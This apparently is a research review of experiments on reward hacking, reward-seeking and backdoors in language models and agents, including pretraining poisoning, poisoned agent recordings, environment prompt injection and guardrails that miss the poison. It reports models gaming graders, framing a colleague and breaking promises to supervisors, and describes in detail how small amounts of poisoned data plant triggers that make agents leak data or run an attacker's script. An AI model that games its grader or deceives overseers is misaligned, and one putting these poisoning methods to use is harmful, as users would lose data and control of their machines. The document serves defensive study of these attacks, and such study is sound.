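| Yudelson and Ivanov | Their own exploration | Both | Almost none |

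Results vary widely across the tests averaged in the middle rows. In the run with an average of 13%, the model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but was misaligned in at most 5.5% of trials on any other test. Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the exploits disabled. The larger of the two models that learned to game from documents was clearly more misaligned than these, but the result for the smaller one was uncertain.

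The synthetic documents may have caused some of the harm. Before any reinforcement learning, they raised misalignment scores in two of the four models that Golechha and colleagues studied, although MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise in theirs. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents might teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait and associate it with a malicious character. A model that discovers exploits one at a time might instead learn them as separate tricks.

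Partway through training, the researchers tried to provoke wider misalignment by adding a prompt that described gaming as a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. The model briefly gamed less, then went back to gaming as before, and still showed no wider misalignment.

Their result doesn't prove that priming was responsible, because they also used different models, tasks and training methods from Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues trained only one of the same models, GPT-OSS-120b, which showed little increase in misalignment even when they told it about the exploits in its prompts. It may be resistant to this kind of spread, although fine-tuning on insecure code did make it misaligned. A better test would train the same model on the same tasks with and without the documents.

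Priming is also partly realistic, because models learn from web text that includes discussions of reward hacking. Future models may therefore know about common exploits before anyone trains them on code. But Golechha and colleagues trained their models on 70,000 documents on the subject without mixing in ordinary text, a much higher concentration than on the web.

The objection about weak environments is stronger against the finding that gaming spreads to other behavior than against the gaming itself. Copying a published repair is a common shortcut in real training, but honest programmers do it too. Forging a test report is harder to mistake for honest work and might do more to teach a model to be a cheat. The Qwen team and the other developers did not report whether agents that learned to look up repairs also became more deceptive.

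### Learning to please the grader

A reward-seeker need not be malicious, but it is hard to tell apart from a model that wants to do what its developers intend, because the two behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about the grader.

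They train two copies of the model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. The first copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. The second learns the reverse. Both then write programs, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotation marks:

gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them.

If the first copy uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users' preference would have a negative gap.

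The experiment requires the two preferences to conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's preference, and models assumed that other authorities shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that contained no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents instead set two of those three against each other, the degree to which the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little. The trend therefore seems specific to the grader, rather than a general increase in how readily the model acts on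 new beliefs.

They also tested honesty with a task in which the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish. In one condition, the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the documents swapped the two preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
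|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The more striking result is the large drop in that rate when the model believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this might do well on an honesty test because it expects honesty to score well, then deceive people when it expects deception to score well.

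Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to game coding tasks by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, GPT-OSS-120b's average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after it learned to game, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them. Yudelson and Ivanov trained versions of the same two models and also found that they pursued rewards more, though they showed little wider misalignment. But these models often failed to look for exploits in unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that any general drive to earn reward was weak.

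The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and vigji saw no such effect in Olmo 3. The trend was clear on short programming tasks and on the task with the broken promise, but mixed on a set of agentic coding exercises, which are closer to what a coding agent does. This may be because the models recalled the synthetic documents less often in those exercises, in which case the method would underestimate reward-seeking there.

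## Experiments that poison pretraining data

Outsiders can reach pretraining data more easily than any other training data, but an enormous amount of ordinary text dilutes whatever they plant there. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more text.

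In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

### A backdoor that produces gibberish

The payload in this experiment was random text rather than an action. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens.

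The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran each configuration three times, which produced 72 models. They had the models continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the output, which is higher when text is less predictable.

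An increase in perplexity of 50 already indicated noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough to backdoor any model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models behaved more alike across sizes with 500 documents than with 250, where the smallest model learned the backdoor later and more weakly than the others.

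Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice as much text help separate the two effects because they change the amount of clean text but not the model's size. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, although these runs cover only a fourfold range in the amount of text.

The researchers also resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

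Neither experiment tested whether a backdoor survives post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The company also argues that the result is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting any text into the data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

An earlier experiment did include post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots. Three of the four planted behaviours survived: producing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which could reveal private instructions) and favouring certain products or false facts. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001%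 of the tokens were poisoned.

The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers, did not measurably survive, unlike the backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted through fine-tuning in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the backdoor, since the trigger often made them incoherent.

### From gibberish to a command

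In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent issue a harmful command. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 at sizes of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their simulated attacker could supply at most 0.1% of that text and knew nothing about the rest of the training.

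Clean post-training then turned each model into a command-line agent through fine-tuning on general and command-line examples, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents, such as change notes, that stated the connection between trigger and payload as fact. The trigger was either a rare string or any file path containing a certain company's name.

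They gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and sampled 32 answers to each. Pass@32 is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the payload. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contained the payload. The table shows averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Trigger | Model size | Declarations, Pass@32 | Declarations, Pass@1 | Demonstrations, Pass@32 |
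|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's file path | 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 0.0% |
| Company's file path | 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 0.3% |
| Company's file path | 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) | 0.0% |

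Pass@32 is the more relevant measure for an attacker who expects many agents to encounter the trigger and needs only one success. Pass@1 is closer to the risk for a user who makes a single request. The largest model's pass@1 was about one in two with the file path and one in 55 with the rare string.

The two measures also show how unevenly the rare string worked. If every request had a 1.8% chance of producing the payload, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on

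1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

of requests. The observed figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a small group of requests. Repeating most of the others would have gained the attacker very little.

Declarations worked much better than demonstrations. The researchers suggest that clean post-training can overwrite a demonstrated way of responding but leaves a stated belief uncorrected. They didn't test this directly, but the agents responded to the company's name about as often in file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents as in paths that had, so the agents had learned more than a list of paths.

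Fine-tuning made the backdoor much more visible. For the 4B model with declarations and the file-path trigger, average Pass@32 was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. In one run, Pass@32 was only 1.3% after pretraining, yet every run ended at 87.9% or higher. The researchers think the pretrained model had not learned the conversation format that the test used. A developer who checked for backdoors only after pretraining could have missed one that appeared in the finished agent.

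### Checking that the trigger was responsible

The researchers put unpoisoned models through the same post-training, and none produced the payload. The poisoned agents never produced it on a separate set of 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the researchers removed the rare string from the test requests, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

They reported no equivalent check for the file path, such as making the same requests with another company's name. The requests they tested were for help setting up a machine, and the example in the appendix even asks for a remote setup script. The results therefore don't show how much the payload depended on the company's name and how much on the kind of request.

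The comparison between 92.7% and 10.5% has the same problem. For the rare string, the researchers excluded requests to download or install software, files or anything else, because these might have triggered the payload on their own. The file path may have worked better partly because a command that downloads and runs a script fits naturally into setting up a machine. An attacker could exploit that advantage, but it means the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger.

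The test also looked for the command in the agent's written answer and didn't measure any damage. A language model judged a sample of these answers and rated 98.5% of the payloads for the file path and 93.7% of those for the rare string as commands that would work as written.

### Number or share of documents

To find out how little poison was enough, the researchers trained more models with declarations and the rare string. Each row below represents one training run, or two where it covers two sizes.

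| Model size | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share | Pass@32 after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
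| 0.6B and 1.7B | 15 and 40 billion | 250 | 0.0003% and 0.0001% | 0.0% |

The number of documents in the first row is calculated from the third row. If 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of the text, a share 200 times as large (0.1%) takes about 500,000. Three more runs, one at each size, used 250 documents and the file-path trigger, and also failed completely.

This seems to contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough, partly because the documents differ in length. At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, 500,000 documents average about 200 tokens each, whereas those in the 250-document study averaged 1,680. A fairer comparison is therefore between 250 long documents, with 420,000 tokens in total, and 2,500 short ones, with about 500,000.

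The results differ widely even with that adjustment. The long documents reliably made models of every size produce gibberish. The short ones made the 4B agent produce the command at least once for about 14 of 1,000 requests, and in 0.07% of individual answers. The command was harder to plant than gibberish because the model had to reproduce it exactly, in an unfamiliar conversation format, after extensive clean training.

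The two findings are compatible, because a near-constant number means only that a particular attack needs about the same number of poisoned documents as the amount of clean text grows. An attack that teaches a more complicated behaviour can need far more documents than one that produces gibberish, and adding documents can still make an attack stronger.

The first three rows can't show whether the number or the share matters, because both fall together when the total amount of text stays the same. The attack may also weaken less sharply than these rows suggest, because the 20.0% comes from the most successful of the three runs at that share, and the least successful reached only 3.8%. The result is higher for 2,500 documents than for 50,000, probably because of noise between training runs.

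The three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents come closer to testing whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters, because the number stays fixed while the share changes. Their results were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, which fit neither a constant effect nor one that rises with the share. However, model size also changed, and each result comes from one run. A better experiment would keep the model size and the poisoned documents the same, vary only the amount of clean text, and repeat each run several times. The 250-document study did this for gibberish, but nobody has done it for an agent's actions.

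Whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters a great deal for large models. With the 11 trillion training tokens in NIST's example, a 0.1% share would be about 55 million documents of 200 tokens each. If the required number were fixed, the 500,000 documents from the smaller experiment would still be enough.

Fine-tuning results give another reason not to rely on the share of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues fixed a fine-tuning set at 30,000 examples and varied how many were poisoned. The trigger made the model answer in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but never when all were. The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, so neither number nor share was enough to predict the outcome.

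The share matters more directly when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the pretraining text and measured the relative rise Δ in the model's perplexity on clean text. The damage approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where the constant C and the exponent a changed with model size and training time. With an exponent of 1, a tenth of the poison would do a tenth of the damage. With an exponent of 2, it would do a hundredth. They proved that the exponent should usually be 2 if the model's best settings change smoothly as poison is added, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. Their proposed explanation is that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, which are hard to keep without also letting in poison.

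### Whether planted text reaches the model

These experiments put poisoned documents directly into the training data, but a real attacker would first have to get them through crawling and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* simulates planted web comments and measures how much each filter removes.

Simple rules about length, repetition and similar features removed the most pages. Only 28.8% of pages passed these rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, leaving about 5.5% of the original pages. The planted comments made little difference, since pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate of 7.2%. Using a language model to revise the comments over several rounds did not significantly raise the pass rate.

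Since 250 documents would take about 6,300 comments, an attacker would need about 63,000 comments to get 2,500 documents into the data and nearly 13 million to get 500,000 in. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so the results might differ for longer documents. The overall estimate of a 0.13% chance of success on a random page also understates the difficulty of posting, because only about 23% of the pages with comment sections let people post without creating an account. For an attacker who used only those pages, the chance would fall to about 0.03%.

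The researchers found no workable way for attackers to poison pretraining data through online adverts. They examined more than a million advertising slots on stored pages and found no text adverts, because adverts load only when a browser displays the page. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, but most of the adverts were in separate frames that text extraction doesn't read. None of the advertising text they could extract came from an advertiser.

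Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training on it. The researchers tested what this does to different kinds of poison:

| Planted content | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Instructions repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger attached to a harmful conversation | 6.7% |
| A plain claim that one product is better than another | 65.3% |

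Rewriting would therefore probably destroy documents like the 250 that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. Declarations are ordinary prose, like the product claims, but they also contain an exact command and sometimes a rare trigger. Nobody has tested whether the command and trigger would survive rewriting.

The researchers also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that favoured one company over a competitor. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, these rates fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model after fine-tuning, but less than 15% remained in the two largest.

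In the agent experiment, by contrast, larger models had stronger backdoors. The experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. A preference for a company affects ordinary answers, so fine-tuning may be more likely to change it than to change a command that appears only after a trigger. Larger models also trained on more text in the preference experiment, whereas the three main agent models all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to one of their four attacks and saw no clear pattern for the others. The effect of size seems to depend on the behaviour and the training, so the increase in backdoor strength from 0.6B to 4B parameters is weak evidence about much larger models.

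### Poison that doesn't contain the behaviour

Even a developer who knew the payload might not find it by searching the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either sequence in the training data. Their benign purpose was to let dataset owners add such a secret and later check whether somebody had trained a model on their data.

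The method works because different texts can change a model's weights in similar ways. The researchers took a trained model and calculated how its weights would change if it learned the secret. They then searched for other text that would push the weights in nearly the same direction. A new model trained on that text moved towards learning the secret, even though the secret never appeared in its training data.

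One experiment poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens for models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, to teach them a secret random sequence of at most ten tokens. The researchers then checked whether the secret's tokens were among each model's most likely predictions. For the largest model, the chance of such a close match without the poisoned data was about 1 in 10^55. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned something about the secret, although the secret was not a useful command.

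For now, the method Bouaziz and colleagues used is easy to defend against. The poisoned texts are mostly nonsense, and a standard quality filter classified all of them as low quality. The attacker must also know how the target model divides text into tokens and must train a similar model to design the poison. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training. Their result is still a reason not to treat a search that finds no known payloads as proof that the data is safe.

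### Differences from full-scale training

No experiment has followed poisoned text from a public website to a working agent. The comment simulation covers how poisoned text gets into the training data, and the agent experiment covers how poisoned data leads an agent to issue a command. The documents in the agent experiment did not go through a realistic filter, so their chance of reaching a model is unknown.

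The agents were also much smaller than the ones people use, with at most 4 billion parameters, and were trained on at most 100 billion tokens of text. They had no mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining in which developers often give extra weight to high-quality data. That stage might weaken a backdoor, or strengthen it if poisoned documents passed as high quality. The reinforcement learning used short tasks with one command each, which is far less training than an agent that works for hours would get.

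The payload was always the same command, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could use pretraining data to make an agent adapt its actions to the system it finds or write a different hidden flaw into each program. The researchers leave both questions open.

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to study these questions at full scale. A developer could include harmless backdoors in a large pretraining run, at several poisoning rates, and test which survive in the finished model. This would measure how vulnerable a real training process is, and researchers could also use the known triggers to test methods for finding backdoors.

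## Experiments that backdoor agents through fine-tuning or weights

When an attacker plants text on the web, its effect has to survive all the training that follows. An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data or publishes a finished model acts much later and can train the harmful action directly.

Two studies from 2024 began this line of work. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned a certain year and secure code otherwise, and the behaviour survived later safety training. The models only produced text, so somebody still had to run the code. In *BadAgent*, Wang and colleagues planted harmful tool use, such as leaking secrets or corrupting files. The trigger could be in the user's request or in a tool's output. According to Syros and colleagues, this behaviour could also persist through clean fine-tuning. But the main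 *BadAgent* experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, far more than an outside contributor could normally supply.

### How few poisoned recordings are enough

Developers often train a small, cheap agent on recordings of a larger one at work. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to exploit this. An attacker could supply poisoned recordings, publish a base model that already contains a backdoor, or tamper with the websites and tools that the larger agent uses while the developer records it.

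The experiments used the benchmarks τ-Bench, in which a customer service agent for an online shop looks up and changes orders, and WebArena, in which an agent carries out tasks on websites. The payload was a tool call that sent the attacker's server the customer's personal details in τ-Bench and the user's goal in WebArena. Most of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

An attacker who contributes recordings needs to control only those recordings. The table shows how often the payload appeared when the researchers added different numbers of poisoned samples to the clean data.

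| Task | Clean samples | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 0% |
| Shop | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 1.0% |
| Shop | 4,000 | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Web | 45,000 | 225 (0.5%) | Above zero |
| Web | 45,000 | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |

In their ethics statement, Boisvert and colleagues say the attack succeeds over 80% of the time with as little as 2% of the data poisoned. That success rate is too low for the web tasks and far too high for the shop, where poisoning 2% of the data achieved almost nothing but 20 more poisoned samples made the attack nearly certain to work. A developer who tested one level of poisoning and saw no effect could therefore wrongly conclude that a slightly higher level is also harmless.

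With 200 poisoned samples in the shop setting, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion, so larger models were not safer. The backdoored agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so their task scores did not reveal the backdoor.

The wording of the trigger strongly affected how often it worked. At a poisoning rate of 5% in the web setting, a trigger in natural language worked 98.2% of the time, while one made of random identifiers worked only 8.4% of the time. Raising the poisoning rate to 25% increased the random trigger's success rate to 59.0% but also made the agent worse at its ordinary tasks. In the pretraining experiments, a rare string was also less effective than a meaningful file path, although those two conditions differed in other ways.

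### Poisoning the environment in which an agent learns

In environment poisoning, the attacker plants instructions where training data is collected, without editing the data directly. For example, a developer might record a capable "teacher" agent browsing websites, then train a smaller "student" agent on the recording. If the teacher obeys an instruction the attacker hid in a page, the recording will include the harmful action. The prompt injection against the teacher thus poisons the student's training data.

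For the shop, Boisvert and colleagues gave the teacher a tool that looked like a compliance log but returned a hidden instruction to leak customer details. This poisoned 200 of the 4,000 samples. For the web tasks, they inserted hidden text into pages that the teacher visited. One language model then labeled each recording with its apparent goal, and another discarded recordings that did not make sense. After this filtering, the training set of about 54,000 samples still contained 1,242 poisoned ones.

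Training raised the rate at which the students followed the same hidden instruction from 17% to 100% in shop trials and from 41% to 91.7% in web trials. The researchers use this comparison to answer the objection that the result is just prompt injection. The attacker still has to show the student the instruction, but training makes the student much more likely to follow it.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the poison. The web student completed 0.6% of its ordinary tasks before fine-tuning and 16.3% afterwards, so some of the rise in obedience could come from the student getting better at using tools in general. A student trained on clean recordings would be a better baseline than one with no fine-tuning.

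A real attacker would also have to control enough of the right pages in advance, whereas the researchers could insert text into the pages their teacher was visiting. The teacher would then have to follow the inserted instruction, and newer models may resist it better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that collected the web recordings.

### Why guardrail models missed the poison

Developers might screen recordings with a guardrail model, a language model trained to flag harmful content, and Boisvert and colleagues tested four. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned samples that the guardrail caught, then the share of clean samples that it flagged by mistake.

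| Guardrail | Poisoned recordings, shop | Poisoned recordings, web | Poisoned environment, shop | Poisoned environment, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

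Leaks are hard to detect mainly because sending data to a server is often legitimate. Whether it is a leak depends on what the user asked for and what the agent did earlier, and these guardrails did not take that history into account. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop samples because it reacted to addresses and card numbers, which are part of normal customer service. Boisvert and colleagues also suspect that the hidden instructions manipulated some of the guardrails.

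AprielGuard did well on the poisoned web pages, but it would have missed more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned samples. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this many are enough to plant a backdoor, because 225 samples had some effect in their other web experiment. However, that experiment used a different kind of poison, and they did not test the claim by training a student model on the filtered data.

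They also tried guardrails that inspect a trained agent's observations and actions as it works, but these helped little. General-purpose models did better as judges on the web tasks, where GPT-5 mini caught every leak without a false alarm, although the larger GPT-5 caught only 29%. On airline customer service tasks, also from τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught no leaks and flagged 89% of harmless cases. An agent browsing a website probably has little reason to send data to an unknown server, whereas a customer service agent handles personal details in nearly every task.

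### Backdoors in published models

Someone who publishes a model controls its entire training but not what users do to it afterwards. To test whether users would accidentally remove a backdoor, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean samples. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time on the airline tasks and 100% on the web tasks. A detector that looks for suspicious changes in the weights caught every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

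The web result is more convincing than the airline result because its clean data came from the same collection the researchers had poisoned, with the poisoned samples left out. In the airline test, only 70 of the clean samples came from airline tasks, and the rest were general examples of tool use.

These tests used only supervised fine-tuning. *Kerkoporta*, a study of coding agents by Syros and colleagues, added reinforcement learning. It used the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which write out their reasoning before they act and are small enough to run on users' own machines. The training data were recordings of about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks, plus poisoned copies. The three payloads erased the agent's workspace, leaked every command the user later typed, or let the attacker connect to the machine.

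Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary tasks, so the researchers used a short period of reinforcement learning to restore their performance. The table tracks the models with the second payload, which leaks commands. The benchmark columns give average scores out of 100.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
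| 4B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

The smaller model ended up better than the original on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other. The larger one remained below the original on both, mostly because more of its runs hit the time limit. Without those runs, it beat the original on TerminalBench-Lite and came within about a point of it on SWE-bench Verified.

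The original models did not receive the extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the backdoor's effect on scores. A clean model with the same extra training might have scored even higher. But someone choosing a model to download would see only the final scores, so the backdoored 4B model could look like an improvement.

### Unfamiliar projects and other harnesses

Boisvert and colleagues needed about 100 poisoned samples, while Syros and colleagues needed several hundred. The difference is probably due in part to where they tested the agents. Boisvert and colleagues used new test tasks, but kept the same shop and tools as in training. Syros and colleagues also put their trigger into five open-source projects that the model had not trained on.

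On those projects, the attack never worked when the number of poisoned recordings was 10% or less of the number of clean ones (up to about 240 poisoned recordings). It worked 33–63% of the time at 25% and 84–95% of the time at 50%. On tasks similar to the training data, it already worked at least 86% of the time at 25%. The researchers also added a harmless counterpart for every poisoned recording, so at the 50% level a quarter of the final training set was poisoned.

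A small amount of poisoned data may therefore be enough to backdoor a specialised agent that works in the environment it was trained in, but not a coding agent that has to handle any project. This is only a partial explanation, because the two teams also used different models and training methods.

The attack on unfamiliar projects also depended on the model's written reasoning. In the poisoned recordings, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had seen the trigger and would carry out the payload. When the researchers removed these notes, the success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to 0% for the 9B model. They regard the version without notes as an adaptation of *BadAgent*'s method, so its failure suggests that results from older agents may not carry over to reasoning models.

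This dependence helps defenders because a model that reveals its payload is easier to catch. The advantage may not last, since Syros and colleagues cite other work that trained backdoored models to produce harmless-looking reasoning. Nobody has combined that technique with their attack.

The harness also mattered. The researchers recorded the poisoned runs in Claude Code, then ran the same two models in that harness and in two others.

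| Harness | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi, an open-source harness | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Codex uses a different command format, which probably explains most of the drop. The payload still worked there without adaptation because modern harnesses present tools to the model in similar, structured ways.

An attacker can also make the harness part of the trigger. Syros and colleagues trained models to attack only when Claude Code offered a particular tool. When the tool was present, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model. It never succeeded without the tool or in Pi. A company that tested such a model in one harness and used it in another could miss the backdoor even if it had guessed the rest of the trigger.

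### Leaking what an agent remembers

The attacks on coding agents require somebody to place an unusual trigger where the agent will read it. Zhang and Pei (2026) avoided this in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. The trigger for their attack, Back-Reveal, is a combination of ordinary words from a chosen subject, so users activate the backdoor themselves by asking normal questions.

Zhang and Pei fine-tuned models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters as assistants for livestreamers, Alzheimer's caregivers, and students of AI. When a trigger appears, the agent looks up stored information about the user, such as a name or location, and sends it out in what looks like a search request. Each trigger took 2,500 training examples. The attack requires that people adopt the model, that the attacker run a server disguised as a search service, and that the agent have both a memory of the user and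 permission to contact outside servers.

The payload appeared in 94–99% of triggered requests in every configuration, always with invented user data. With triggers of two or more words, it appeared in at most 0.3% of 5,000 unrelated requests. Those requests were general, so they provide little evidence of how often an innocent question on the same subject would set off the backdoor. Performance on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by about 0.9%. Zhang and Pei do not report an equivalent test of ordinary tool use, where users might be more likely to notice a change.

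The attacker's server can also reply with text that leads the agent to ask for missing details. In 81–87% of Zhang and Pei's tests, such text got past software that ranks search results and filters out hostile instructions. These filters inspect incoming text, so they would not stop the stolen data from leaving.

Zhang and Pei estimated, rather than measured, how much a longer conversation would leak. They assume that each successful turn reveals up to two new items from a profile of ten. For a user who always cooperates, they calculate an average of about 7.8 leaked items after five turns. If each turn has only a 25% chance of keeping the user engaged and the trigger active, the estimate falls to about 0.8.

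A trigger can remain active after the step in which it first appears. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web and drive, by placing triggers in one part of an agent's workflow and following them through later steps. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted in 43.6% of attacks on planning, 60.3% of attacks on tool use and 78.0% of attacks on memory. The high rate for memory makes sense because an agent may read the same stored entry many times.

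These rates measure how long a trigger lasts, not how often it causes harm, so they can't be compared with Back-Reveal's success rates. The attacker also needs a different kind of access, to the part of the workflow that carries the trigger.

### Cheap attacks and their likelihood

Some attacks need very little money or data. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, reports an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). She first taught the model a coding style, which it kept even when she told it to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The model also produced the flaw when given requests on unfamiliar subjects,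 and she found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

The experiment's price makes it look like stronger evidence about agents than it is. The payload was vulnerable code, not a tool call, so somebody would still have to run it. Antipov gives no success rate, model size or measure of ordinary performance. He also says the flaw appeared regularly and doesn't mention a trigger. A flaw that appears all the time is easier to plant than a well-hidden backdoor, and ordinary code review is much more likely to find it.

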